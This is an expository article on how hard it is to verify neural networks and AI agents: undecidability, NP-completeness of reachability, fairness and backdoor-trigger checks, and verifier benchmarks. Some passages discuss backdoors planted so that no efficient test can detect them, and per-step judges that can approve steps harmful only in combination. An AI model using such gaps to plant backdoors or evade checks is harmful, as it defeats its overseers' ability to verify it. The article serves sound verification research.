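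Melo and colleagues also give an informal argument in which a model contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on the model's own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicted. A feedforward network cannot do this to a verifier that works by exhaustive search, because a single forward pass would have to include 2^L forward passes of the same network.

They also claim that if a system is sure to halt, its other properties become decidable. This holds only if the inputs are limited. For any Turing machine T, we can write a program that, given a number n, runs T for n steps and outputs "alarm" if T has halted by then and "fine" if not. This program halts on every input, but it always outputs "fine" exactly when T never halts, so no algorithm can decide for every T whether the program always outputs "fine".

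Undecidability requires both unlimited memory and unlimited running time. A deterministic system that has b bits of memory and receives no new input can be in at most 2^b different states. If it is still running after 2^b steps, it has repeated a state and will cycle forever. With 20 bits of memory, running the system for about a million steps is therefore enough to determine whether it ever stops. If the number of steps is limited, unlimited memory makes no difference, because a Turing machine can visit at most a million cells in a million steps.

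Undecidability returns when a system has both unlimited steps and unlimited memory. The memory can be a tape, a disk or the digits of a single number. Inputs of unlimited length can supply both, as in the program that outputs "alarm" or "fine".

### A Turing machine in four numbers

A neural network can use the digits of a number as memory. In 1991, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines in this way. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove a version for ReLU networks with a width of only four, meaning that no hidden layer has more than four neurons. The network takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs four new ones, which become its next input. They hold the following information:

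- the tape to the left of the machine's head, in reverse order;
- the machine's state, followed by the rest of the tape;
- temporary values;
- an error flag.

The encoding uses base 4. A tape symbol 0 becomes the digit 1, and a tape symbol 1 becomes the digit 3. Leaving the machine's state aside, the tape 101 becomes the digits 3, 1, 3, so the number is

3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375.

To read the first symbol of a number x, the network computes

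lead(x) = 1 + 8·ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8·ReLU(x − 3/4).

For x = 0.859375 this gives 1 + 2.875 − 0.875 = 3, so the first symbol is 1. To remove it, the network computes 4x − lead(x), which is 3.4375 − 3 = 0.4375. This is the code for the remaining tape, 01. Applying lead to 0.4375 gives 1, so the next symbol is 0.

To put a symbol in front of a tape, the network does the reverse calculation, adding the symbol's digit and dividing by 4. For example, (0.4375 + 3)/4 = 0.859375. When the machine's head moves right, the network removes a digit from one half of the tape and puts a digit in front of the other half. The machine's rules are a finite list of cases, so the network's fixed weights can represent them. Each step of the machine then takes a constant number of forward passes.

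Ordinary binary digits would not work. The binary fractions 0.0111... and 0.1 are the same number, so two different tapes would have the same code. Reading the first bit would also require a function that jumps at 1/2, but a ReLU network's output is continuous. With the digits 1 and 3, every code that starts with 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and every code that starts with 3 lies between 3/4 and 1, so the function lead can rise gradually in the gap between them.

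Most numbers do not encode a tape, but a verifier usually checks every point in a region, including those numbers. For instance, 1/8 is not a valid code because its first base-4 digit is 0. Without a safeguard, the network might turn it into something that looks like a successful run, so the network checks the first digit before each step. For 1/8, this check raises the error flag from 0 to 1/2, and the flag can never fall again. The target region requires a flag of 0, so 1/8 cannot produce a false yes.

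Bournez and colleagues use this construction to study reachability, the problem of deciding whether repeatedly applying a network takes at least one point in a starting region to a target region. The problem may also limit the number of iterations.

| Limit on iterations | Complexity of reachability |
|---|---|
| Written in unary, as one mark per iteration | NP-complete |
| Written in binary | NEXP-complete |
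| None | undecidable |

A limit of one million takes a million marks in unary but only 20 digits in binary, so a short instance in binary can describe a very long run. NEXP is like NP, except that checking a yes-answer may take exponential time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

If the simulated machine is a universal Turing machine, a single network can simulate every program. No algorithm can then determine which of that network's infinitely many starting points ever lead to the target.

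The result depends on exact arithmetic. Removing a symbol multiplies the number and any error in it by 4, so k removals multiply an error by 4^k. Each tape cell takes up one base-4 digit, or two bits, so a standard double-precision number, which has 53 significant bits, holds about 26 cells. Rounding cannot restore later cells, because tapes that agree on their first m cells have codes that differ by at most 4^(−m).

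If an ordinary computer stores each of the four numbers in 64 bits, they have at most 2^256, or about 10^77, possible combinations. The iterated network must therefore eventually repeat itself, so reachability from any given starting point is decidable. The theorem about the unlimited case no longer applies, although the repetition would take too long to wait for.

Without a limit on iterations, even approximating the network's worst-case output to within any error below 1/4 is undecidable. This result allows error only in the answer and still requires the network to calculate exactly.

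Bournez and colleagues construct their network's weights rather than training them. They note that the network stretches distances every time it moves the tape. They expect a network that never increases distances to avoid the two harder cases in the table, but they have not proved it. They also leave open whether their method extends to attention, the central operation in the transformers behind most large language models.

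### Models that read inputs of any length

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, and in theory the sequence can be as long as we like. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, study an alternative to the transformer that reads one token at a time and updates a list of numbers h. The update has the form

hₜ = gate(xₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + inc(xₜ),

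where xₜ represents the current token. The gate determines how much of the old list the model keeps, and inc adds something new. Alsmann and Lange ask whether any input sequence at all makes a given model output "accept". Many safety questions reduce to this one. For example, a filter rejects every input with a suspicious symbol exactly when there is no accepted input that contains one.

The problem is undecidable in general. The proof uses Minsky machines, which have only two counters and can add one, subtract one or test for zero, but are as powerful as Turing machines. The input sequence is a transcript of a supposed run of such a machine, with one token for each step. The model tracks the counters by adding 1 or −1 as it reads, and checks that every step follows the rules. It accepts only a correct transcript that ends in the machine's final state. Such a transcript exists exactly when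 the machine halts.

The model always finishes because it reads each transcript once. The transcript provides the unlimited steps, and the counters provide the unlimited memory. Counting to n takes about log₂ n bits, so the problem stays undecidable even if numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

Two restrictions make it decidable. The table gives the results for models whose gate multiplies each number in the list separately.

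| Restriction | Complexity |
|---|---|
| None, or precision that grows logarithmically | undecidable |
| Maximum input length, written in unary | NP-complete |
| Maximum input length, written in binary | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |
| Constant number of bits, or a number of bits written in unary | PSPACE-complete |
| Number of bits written in binary | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount. With a fixed number of bits, the list h has only finitely many possible values. If h takes the same values twice while the model reads an accepted sequence, we can cut out the tokens in between and the model will still accept. So if the model accepts any sequence, it accepts one of at most exponential length, and an algorithm can search for it.

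Alsmann and Lange cite work by Sälzer and colleagues on transformers that read a whole sequence and then accept or reject it, with complexity results similar to their own. Großmann reports that Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) found that verifying simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with unique hard attention, an idealised form in which each position takes information from exactly one other position instead of a weighted average. EXPSPACE-complete problems are decidable, but they need exponential memory in the worst case.

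Deployed language models meet both restrictions, since they store each number in a fixed number of bits and have a maximum context length. The undecidability results therefore do not apply to a single pass of such a model.

### Agents with external storage

Among real systems, an agent that can save files is probably the closest to a Turing machine. An agent is a language model run in a loop by software that carries out the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it. A Turing machine consists of a finite set of rules and a tape. In an agent, the model with its limited context can serve as the rules, and the files can serve as the tape. The model can continue a long calculation from its saved notes even when the earlier steps are no longer in its context.

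Even a single reply may never end, because the model might not produce the token that marks the end of the text. Developers therefore limit the number of tokens in each reply. Melo and colleagues point out that an agent calls the model repeatedly in a loop, so the limit on each reply does not limit the whole run.

The halting problem would apply in full only if the agent had storage that its owners could always extend and no limit on its number of steps. The model would also have to be able to simulate any machine for any number of steps without an uncorrected mistake. Then no algorithm could decide, for every possible set of starting files, whether the agent would ever delete the customer database.

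A real agent with a one-terabyte disk has about 8 × 10¹² bits of storage, and the number of possible contents has about 2.4 trillion digits. Waiting for the agent to repeat a state makes the question decidable in theory, but it would take too long in practice. A time limit helps far more. To find out whether the agent will delete the database within its next 10,000 steps, an engineer can run a copy in isolation for 10,000 steps, provided the copy gets the same random draws and the same replies from websites and users.

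### Huge finite bounds and provable designs

Defenders of the undecidability arguments can reply that finiteness is a technicality. Melo and colleagues note that every real computer has finite memory, so all questions about it are decidable in theory, but a system with a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 states. Checking one computer exhaustively, they add, would take a much bigger computer, and checking that one would take a bigger one still.

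The reply is a good objection to exhaustive search but a weak defence of the undecidability arguments, because a proof about unlimited systems does not apply to a limited one just because the limit is large. The difficulty of checking a large finite system is a question for complexity theory, and it depends on which methods are available besides trying every case. The verifier also does not always have to be larger than the system, since a short program can check a long proof and people can examine that program by hand.

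Melo and colleagues propose making the bounds small enough to be useful. They suggest a limit of around 2^80 instead of 2^1,000,000, with about 32 final states that specialists could inspect one by one. Even 2^80 checks, at a billion a second, would take one processor 38 million years, or a billion processors two weeks.

Their main proposal avoids the search by making the property part of the design. They start with components that provably have the property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For example, if the last step of a network replaces negative outputs with 0 and outputs above 1 with 1, we can prove in one line that the final output is always between 0 and 1, however many weights the network has.

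A more general version is a filter that runs the judge on every output and replaces any output that fails with an approved one. The earlier network with 300 yes-or-no inputs, for example, must never output yes for a patient under 18. A filter that changes any yes for such a patient to no guarantees this property without any search. This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because the designer never has to decide whether an arbitrary program has the property.

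Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated proposals of this kind and rejected them. They argued that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would use a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input. But when a system has a filter, only the system's outermost layer has to be simple. The model inside can be as complicated as its developers like, provided it halts or a time limit stops it.

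The guarantee requires the judge to run every time, and the substituted outputs may be of little use. "The Unverifiability of AGI Alignment" makes a similar point about systems that must attach a proof of safety to each action. Checking the proof is fast, but the system cannot carry out a safe action whose proof is too long. If the system is an agent, a judge that checks one output at a time may also approve steps that are harmless individually but harmful together.

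The filter also guarantees only what the judge tests. It is easy to write a program that checks a rule about a patient's age, but nobody knows how to write one that detects every way of harming people. Melo and colleagues regard this as the main practical difficulty of their proposal.

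## How hard is it to settle what a fixed network does on all its inputs?

Some requirements on a network are easy to state exactly, and then the only obstacle to checking them is time. Examples are a maximum drug dose, a ban on letting gender affect a loan decision, and robustness, which can be defined, for example, as the network's answer staying the same when the pixels of an image change by no more than a stated total. Checking such a requirement means answering the all-inputs question for a fixed network. By contrast, Bollig remarks that nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need a network.

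### The reachability question

Theorists mostly study one version of this question, which they call reachability. An instance consists of a ReLU network, a region of inputs and a forbidden region of outputs. Linear inequalities such as 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 10 or y ≥ 8 mark out both regions. The question is whether any input in the region gives a forbidden output. (Bournez and colleagues asked the same about iterated networks, but here the network runs only once.)

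The two-neuron network from earlier computes the distance between its inputs. If both inputs lie between 0 and 10, its output can reach 8, for instance on (9, 1). It can't reach 12, because two numbers in that range are at most 10 apart. We know this only because we recognise the function. A general method has to work for networks that nobody understands, and it can't try every input, since there are infinitely many real numbers between 0 and 10.

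### Why a yes-answer is easy to check

A ReLU neuron either passes its input on unchanged (it is active) or outputs zero (it is inactive). If we fix which neurons are active, the network only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants, so it computes a linear function. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, summarise the proof that reachability is in NP, which rests on this fact:

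1. Guess which neurons are active.
2. Replace each active neuron by its input and each inactive one by zero.
3. Write down the inequalities for the input region and the forbidden region, plus one for each neuron to ensure that the guess is right.
4. Find out whether all the inequalities have a common solution.

Step 4 is a linear program, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. "Guess" means only that the list of active neurons is the evidence.

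The two-neuron network has four possible lists of active neurons to check against the forbidden region y ≥ 12. If only the first neuron is active, the output is x₁ − x₂, which can't reach 12 when both inputs lie between 0 and 10. If only the second is active, the output is x₂ − x₁, which can't reach 12 either. If both or neither are active, the inputs must be equal and the output is 0. These four short calculations prove that none of the infinitely many inputs in this range produces an output in the forbidden region.

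The number of lists doubles with each neuron and is already 131,072 for 17 neurons. Because the number is finite, reachability is decidable even when the inputs are real numbers, but going through every list soon becomes infeasible. One list that works is enough for a yes-answer, but reaching a no-answer this way requires ruling out every list.

### A formula turned into a network

To show that reachability is NP-complete, we also have to translate satisfiability into it. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, does this with a network that counts how many clauses of a formula are true. (A clause is one of the formula's brackets.) The network has one input for each variable. In the first layer, two neurons produce a value for "a" and two more produce a value for "not a":

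- value of "a" = 2·ReLU(a − 1/2) − 2·ReLU(a − 1)
- value of "not a" = 2·ReLU(1/2 − a) − 2·ReLU(−a)

The value of "a" is 0 when the input is at most 1/2, then rises to 1 when the input reaches 1 and stays there. The value of "not a" is 1 when the input is 0 or less and falls to 0 when the input reaches 1/2. The two values are never positive at the same time.

Each clause also gets two neurons. They add up the values of its three parts to get a sum s and compute ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which caps the sum at 1. A last neuron adds up the clause values.

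For the formula

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c),

the network needs four neurons for each of the three variables, two for each of the two clauses and one for the output. That makes 17 besides the inputs.

Consider the input (1, 0, 0), which stands for a true, b false and c false:

1. For a = 1, the value of "a" is 2·(1/2) − 2·0 = 1 and the value of "not a" is 0.
2. For b = 0 and c = 0, the values of "b" and "c" are 0, and the values of "not b" and "not c" are 1.
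3. The first clause has the sum 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, so its value is 1 − 0 = 1.
4. The second clause has the sum 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so its value is also 1.
5. The output is 1 + 1 = 2.

Both clauses are indeed true under this assignment. Some other inputs give less:

| Input (a, b, c) | First clause | Second clause | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
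| (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network can output 2 exactly when the formula can be satisfied. If an assignment makes both clauses true, the corresponding input of zeros and ones gives 2. Conversely, if some input gives 2, even one with fractional entries, both clause values must be 1, so each clause contains at least one part with a positive value. Rounding entries above 1/2 up to 1 and the others down to 0 makes every such part true, so the rounded input satisfies both clauses.

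The same argument works for a formula with any number m of clauses, and the question is then whether the output can reach m. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, the network has 1,201 neurons, and a computer can write down its weights almost instantly. A fast algorithm for reachability would therefore give a fast algorithm for satisfiability.

Guy Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that reachability is NP-complete. In their 2026 paper, Alsmann, Sälzer and Lange credit the proof to a 2021 paper by Sälzer and Lange. The 2021 construction needs extra neurons to force every input to be exactly 0 or 1. Wurm's construction doesn't need them, because rounding an input between 0 and 1 never lowers the output.

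### Rounding does not make the problem easier

The 2021 proof assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. The undecidability results for iterated networks depend on exact arithmetic, but Alsmann and colleagues show that NP-hardness does not. The weights in the hardness proof are all simple numbers such as 0, 1 and 1/2, which practically every number format can store exactly. Rounding also makes membership in NP simpler to show, because the evidence can be the input itself, which one forward pass can check.

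The complexity can rise if the requirement refers to individual bits of the inputs and outputs. An earlier paper had shown such a problem to be PSPACE-hard, and readers had attributed the hardness to rounding. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the richer language for stating requirements, but their own results suggest that the language is only part of the explanation. If the network's weights are already in the rounded format, the problem with the richer language is still NP-complete. It becomes PSPACE-complete, at least for fixed-point numbers, when the instance states the number of bits separately in binary, because a short instance can then require extremely long numbers.

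A 2021 result may matter more in practice. It showed that a proof assuming exact arithmetic can fail for the network that actually runs, which rounds its arithmetic.

### Fairness, triggers and uncertain weights

The bank wants a guarantee that its loan-scoring network never gives different decisions to two applicants who differ only in gender. Whether the network meets this guarantee is a question in co-NP, the class of problems whose no-answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time when given suitable evidence. Here the evidence is a pair of such applicants who get different decisions.

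Wurm proves that this question is co-NP-complete by adding a few neurons to the formula network. Let M be the output of the network above, and let g = ReLU(M − 1). Then g reaches 1 if the formula is satisfiable, and a version of g for an unsatisfiable formula would be 0 everywhere. Add an input t for gender, with the value 0 or 1, and let the bank approve a loan if the score

2 − 2·ReLU(g + t − 1)

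is above 1. When t = 0, the score is always 2. When t = 1, the score is 2 − 2g, so the applicant with the data (1, 0, 0) gets a score of 0. The bank approves this applicant if t is 0 and rejects the same applicant if t is 1. If the formula were unsatisfiable, it would approve everyone. A fast and exact fairness test for all networks would therefore solve satisfiability.

Wurm shows that several other questions about ReLU networks are co-NP-complete, including whether two networks always give the same output and whether a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. A program that answers one of these questions can answer the others once they are converted into the form it accepts.

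Wurm determines the complexity of such questions from their quantifiers, using a theorem that Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985. A backdoored image classifier works normally unless the image contains a trigger, a small patch with certain pixel values that makes the classifier give the attacker's chosen answer whatever the rest of the image shows. Questions about a backdoor need two quantifiers, because they ask whether there is a patch such that, for every image containing it, the classifier gives that answer. If the patch can contain only finitely many values, the problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no method can solve it with polynomially many calls to a robustness checker.

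The formula network also shows why the restriction to finitely many values matters. Suppose the attacker wants to keep the output below 1.5 and controls a and c, while b stands for the rest of the image. The attacker fails with zeros and ones, because both clauses are true if c is 1, and if c is 0, setting b to the opposite of a makes both true. But with a = 1/2 and c = 0, the values of "a", "not a" and "c" are all zero. The first clause then depends only on "b" and the second only on "not b", so the output is at most 1.

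Programs that search for triggers often treat the patch values as continuous. Wurm suggests that this may be why they report triggers that nobody planted. The explanation seems to fit on/off inputs better than photographs, because a pixel with 256 shades can take the value 127/255, which is close enough to 1/2 for the trick to work here and keep the output below 1.01.

Memory errors or imprecise analogue hardware can also alter a network's weights, and an engineer may ask whether any alteration within the tolerance, together with some input, leads to a forbidden output. The calculation is then no longer linear between one ReLU and the next, because the network multiplies unknown inputs by unknown weights instead of by known numbers.

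For example, suppose a fault is dangerous only if two weights p and q, each between 1/2 and 2, satisfy q = 2p and pq = 1. The only solution is p = 1/√2 and q = √2. Both numbers have infinitely many digits, so nobody can write out the faulty weights as evidence.

Wurm shows that this problem is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that can be reduced in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class contains NP and lies within PSPACE, so the problem is decidable. It is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks without ReLUs, for which reachability with fixed weights is in P. More precise hardware doesn't make the problem easier, because the result also holds for very small tolerances. But the result treats weights as real numbers. If a digital chip stores every weight in 16 bits, the altered weights and the input are short enough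 to serve as evidence, so the problem is in NP.

| Question about a ReLU network | Quantifiers | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Can an input in the region give a forbidden output? | there is an input | NP-complete |
| Is the decision independent of gender? | for every applicant | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a trigger with values from a finite list? | there is a patch, for every image | complete for the second level |
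| Can an error in the weights lead to a forbidden output? | there are weights and an input | ∃ℝ-complete |

### What NP-completeness leaves open

If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm answers the reachability question correctly for every ReLU network. The same assumption rules out some approximations. The formula network's highest output is m if the formula is satisfiable and at most m − 1 otherwise, so a polynomial-time algorithm that always estimated a network's highest output with an error of less than 1/2 could distinguish the two cases and solve satisfiability.

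Looser bounds can still be easy to prove. Each clause value lies between 0 and 1, so the output for two clauses is at most 2. This proves that the output never reaches 3, but it doesn't settle whether the output reaches 2. A method that computes such bounds never labels an unsafe network safe, but it sometimes returns "don't know".

An exact answer is also feasible for many restricted classes of networks. For example, in a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, each neuron switches between active and inactive along a straight line in the plane of inputs. Because 1,000 lines divide a plane into at most 500,501 pieces, an exact verifier needs about half a million small linear programs, rather than one for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs, so this works only for networks with few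 inputs.

Developers can also choose a design that makes the question easy to answer, as Wurm recommends for risk scores. If a ReLU network has no negative weights, raising an input never lowers the output. Developers can confirm this by checking each weight once, but for arbitrary networks, deciding whether raising an input never lowers the output is co-NP-complete.

As with satisfiability, the question may be easy to answer for a particular network. In the example, any input with c = 1 gives an output of 2.

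### "The Alignment Trap"

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) draws a far more general conclusion from a theorem of this kind. Yao gives five arguments that safe and highly capable AI is impossible, one of which is that verifying safety is co-NP-complete. Yao infers that nobody could verify a complex AI "in the lifetime of the universe".

Yao's theorem is close to the results above. It considers a system with m binary inputs that acts safely when a certain formula is true and unsafely when it is false. The system is safe on every input exactly when the formula is true under every assignment, and deciding this is a standard co-NP-complete problem. The proof is sound for perfect safety.

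Like any hardness theorem, Yao's doesn't give a running time for a single system. Yao assumes that advanced systems can represent any function of m binary inputs, which ensures that hard instances exist among the possible systems. The paper has no theorem about whether a developer's actual system is one of them.

Yao also claims that the result covers realistic standards, under which a system may fail on a small fraction of inputs. For a system with m binary inputs, however, the proof covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, which allow no failures at all. Yao nevertheless applies it to a tolerance of one in a billion and says that this lies in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. But 2⁻ᵐ shrinks as m grows, so a fixed tolerance lies further outside that region the more complex the system is. One in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only if m is at most 29, and a system with 29 binary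 inputs has about 537 million possible inputs, which a computer that checks a billion a second would get through in about half a second. For 300 inputs, the proof would need a tolerance below 5 × 10⁻⁹¹.

A different construction could repair part of the claim. It uses a system known to fail on exactly as many inputs as the standard allows, with a formula that determines whether it fails on one more. Deciding exactly whether this system meets the standard is as hard as before, because it requires detecting a single additional failure, but hardly any safety standard depends on that. Tens of billions of random inputs are enough to tell a failure rate of one in a billion from two in a billion, however many inputs the system has.

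Random inputs are no use if someone is looking for the failures, and Yao anticipates this objection. Yao argues that worst-case analysis is right for advanced AI because capable systems seek out rare situations and one failure could be catastrophic. This is a good reason to require that a system be safe on its worst input, but the "worst case" in the theorem is the system that is hardest to verify. A developer can accept that a network must be safe on every input and still have a network for which this is easy to prove.

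The hardest systems would matter if somebody chose them on purpose. Yao also has a theorem about this case, using a system whose harmful behaviour depends on a cryptographic function with a secret key. Yao claims that any circuit able to determine whether this one system is safe must be exponentially large. As stated, this can't be true, because a small circuit that always outputs "unsafe" gives the right answer for an unsafe system. Testing would also expose the system easily, because it is harmful on about half of its inputs and twenty random tests would miss the problem only about once in a million attempts.

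The idea behind the theorem is sounder than the theorem itself. Wurm cites a result by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that leaves no efficient test able to distinguish the network from an honestly trained one. Anyone buying a network from an untrusted supplier has reason to worry about this, since the supplier may have deliberately chosen one that is hard to check.

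## Are the networks that training produces hard cases?

Most developers don't want to make their networks hard to check. If P differs from NP, every fast verifier fails on infinitely many networks, but the hardness theorems don't establish whether training ever produces one of them.

### Hard in theory, routine in practice

Engineers use programs called SAT solvers to check software and plan deliveries. These programs solve satisfiability problems whose formulas can have millions of variables and clauses. The formulas contain a lot of structure that the solvers exploit, such as long chains in which fixing one variable determines the next. Random formulas with about 4.3 clauses per variable have little structure, and the same solvers can fail on them even when they have fewer than a thousand variables.

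The simplex method for linear programs is another precedent. The inequalities of a linear program define a region with flat sides, and the method moves from corner to corner in search of a better solution. In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed programs with n variables on which the method visits all 2ⁿ corners. By then, companies had used the method for two decades, and it usually finished quickly on their problems.

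Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists reasons why a practical problem can be easier than its complexity class suggests. They include the following:

- Randomised algorithms may be faster, at the price of a small chance of error.
- Typical instances may be easier than the worst ones.
- A specialised algorithm can exploit features that the instances have in common.
- An approximate answer may be enough. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.
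- People can change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor for robots to follow.
- Better hardware and code can make a program thousands of times faster, which complexity classes ignore.

The essay discusses what AI can achieve, not whether anyone can predict it. Gwern was answering writers such as Ramez Naam, who argued that computational complexity will keep AI from improving itself explosively. The list only partly applies to prediction. A nearly shortest route is almost as good as the shortest, but a proof covering nearly all inputs does not rule out a failure on the rest. The other gaps may still help a verifier.

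### Smoothed analysis

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed smoothed analysis to explain why the simplex method works so well. An adversary picks any instance, and random noise then slightly changes each number in it. The smoothed running time is the average over the noise for the adversary's worst choice. For a version of the simplex method, Spielman and Teng proved that this average grows only polynomially with the size of the linear program and the inverse of the noise level. Slow cases such as the Klee–Minty programs depend on finely tuned numbers, and a small random change to those numbers is enough to eliminate the slowdown.

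Trained weights are much less regular than those of the formula networks in the hardness proofs, but *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that this irregularity is not enough to make exact verification easy.

In Soltanalian's model, the adversary picks a network, a box of inputs and a threshold that the output must not exceed. Each weight or bias q then becomes q + σZ, where Z is drawn from the standard normal distribution and σ is the noise level. The model rounds the result to a fixed number of binary digits and clips it to between −2 and 2. The input box and the threshold stay the same.

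A verifier is sound if its answers are always right and complete if it always gives an answer. Soltanalian proves that, unless NP is contained in BPP, no sound and complete verifier has an expected running time polynomial in the network's size, the number of bits and 1/σ for every base network. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time, erring with probability at most one third on every instance. Few specialists expect it to contain NP. The result already holds at σ = 1/2048 for networks with one hidden layer.

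The proof has to ensure that the noise rarely changes the right answer. In the formula network from the previous section, the highest outputs for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas can differ by only 1, and noise in thousands of weights can easily add up to more than that. Soltanalian therefore uses Johan Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false.

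In a network with four ReLU neurons per clause, the highest output is a third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together, so this difference becomes a wide gap. For 6,000 clauses, the highest output is 2,000 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1,800 otherwise, so the threshold is set at 1,900. The network has up to 84,004 weights and biases. Noise in all of them shifts the output by at most about 52 on average, and the probability that it changes the answer is below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

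The theorem still lets an adversary choose the base network, and the network with noise added remains close to one that encodes a formula. Training does not produce networks this way, and Soltanalian makes no claim about typical trained networks.

### How verifiers work

Most of what we know about trained networks comes from running verifiers on them. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the main methods. We can try them on the two-neuron network, again using the claim that its output stays below 12 when both inputs are between 0 and 10.

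1. *Interval bounds.* The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −10 and 10, so each neuron's value lies between 0 and 10 and the output is at most 20. This is true but too loose to prove the claim. The method ignores the fact that the two neurons can't both reach 10 at once.
2. *Linear bounds.* For any z between −10 and 10, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 10)/2. The first neuron is therefore at most (x₁ − x₂ + 10)/2 and the second at most (x₂ − x₁ + 10)/2. In the sum, the inputs cancel out and leave 10, which proves the claim.
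3. *Branching.* If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier picks a neuron and considers the cases where it is active and inactive separately. In the example, one split would have rescued even the interval method, because at most one neuron is active in each case and the output is then at most 10.

Specialists call this combination branch and bound. In the worst case it still checks every pattern of active and inactive neurons, but it checks far fewer cases if the bounds settle most of them early. It never needs to split on a neuron that stays active or stays inactive throughout the input region. Most verifiers also search for a counterexample by changing an input step by step to push the output towards the forbidden region. One of the best verifiers, α,β-CROWN, tunes its linear bounds separately for each neuron and can process thousands of cases at once on a GPU.

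### The 2026 verification competition

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on a common set of instances. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 instances, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters (weights and biases) to about 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances (94%), finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The average time limit for each benchmark, a set of related instances, ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes.

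| Networks | Parameters | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Networks that encode 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 100% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Image classifiers for 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic sign classifiers with mostly binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
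| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

Size is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved every instance on the largest network but left more than a third unsolved on transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The networks that encode formulas, which are much like those in the hardness proofs, were easy at this size (at most 100 variables), and four verifiers solved all of them. On the traffic sign classifiers, the verifiers solved instances only by finding counterexamples and never proved a property.

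A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, although it solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances. The benchmark excludes nearly all transformer instances with known counterexamples, so a wrong proof would probably go unnoticed.

The overall 94% figure is not an estimate for trained networks in general. Researchers proposed the benchmarks, and the teams that built the verifiers voted on which to put in the main track and chose their own settings. One benchmark with tiny sentence classifiers supplied 1,080 of the instances, and without it the winner's share falls to 91%. Some selection made the test harder, since the creators of the CIFAR-100 benchmark left out images that simple linear bounds could already settle.

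Many instances needed no branching. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that looks for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits a problem into cases, solved 46% of the main track. On CIFAR-100, however, it found no proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 127.

An instance may also be unsolved only because existing methods aren't good enough. When researchers first tried to verify the collision-avoidance networks, run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each.

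### What makes an instance difficult

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) proposes five measures of difficulty that researchers can estimate without running a full verifier. The last column gives each measure's value for the claim that the two-neuron network's output stays below 12.

| Measure | What it estimates | Example |
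|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin | how close the network comes to violating the claim | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Relative interval gap | how much interval bounds overshoot, relative to the margin | (20 − 10)/2 = 5 |
| Unstable fraction | the share of neurons that interval bounds can't fix as active or inactive | 2 of 2 = 1 |
| Local-region complexity | the logarithm of the number of different linear behaviours | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
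| Effective dimension | how many inputs the margin depends on | 2 |

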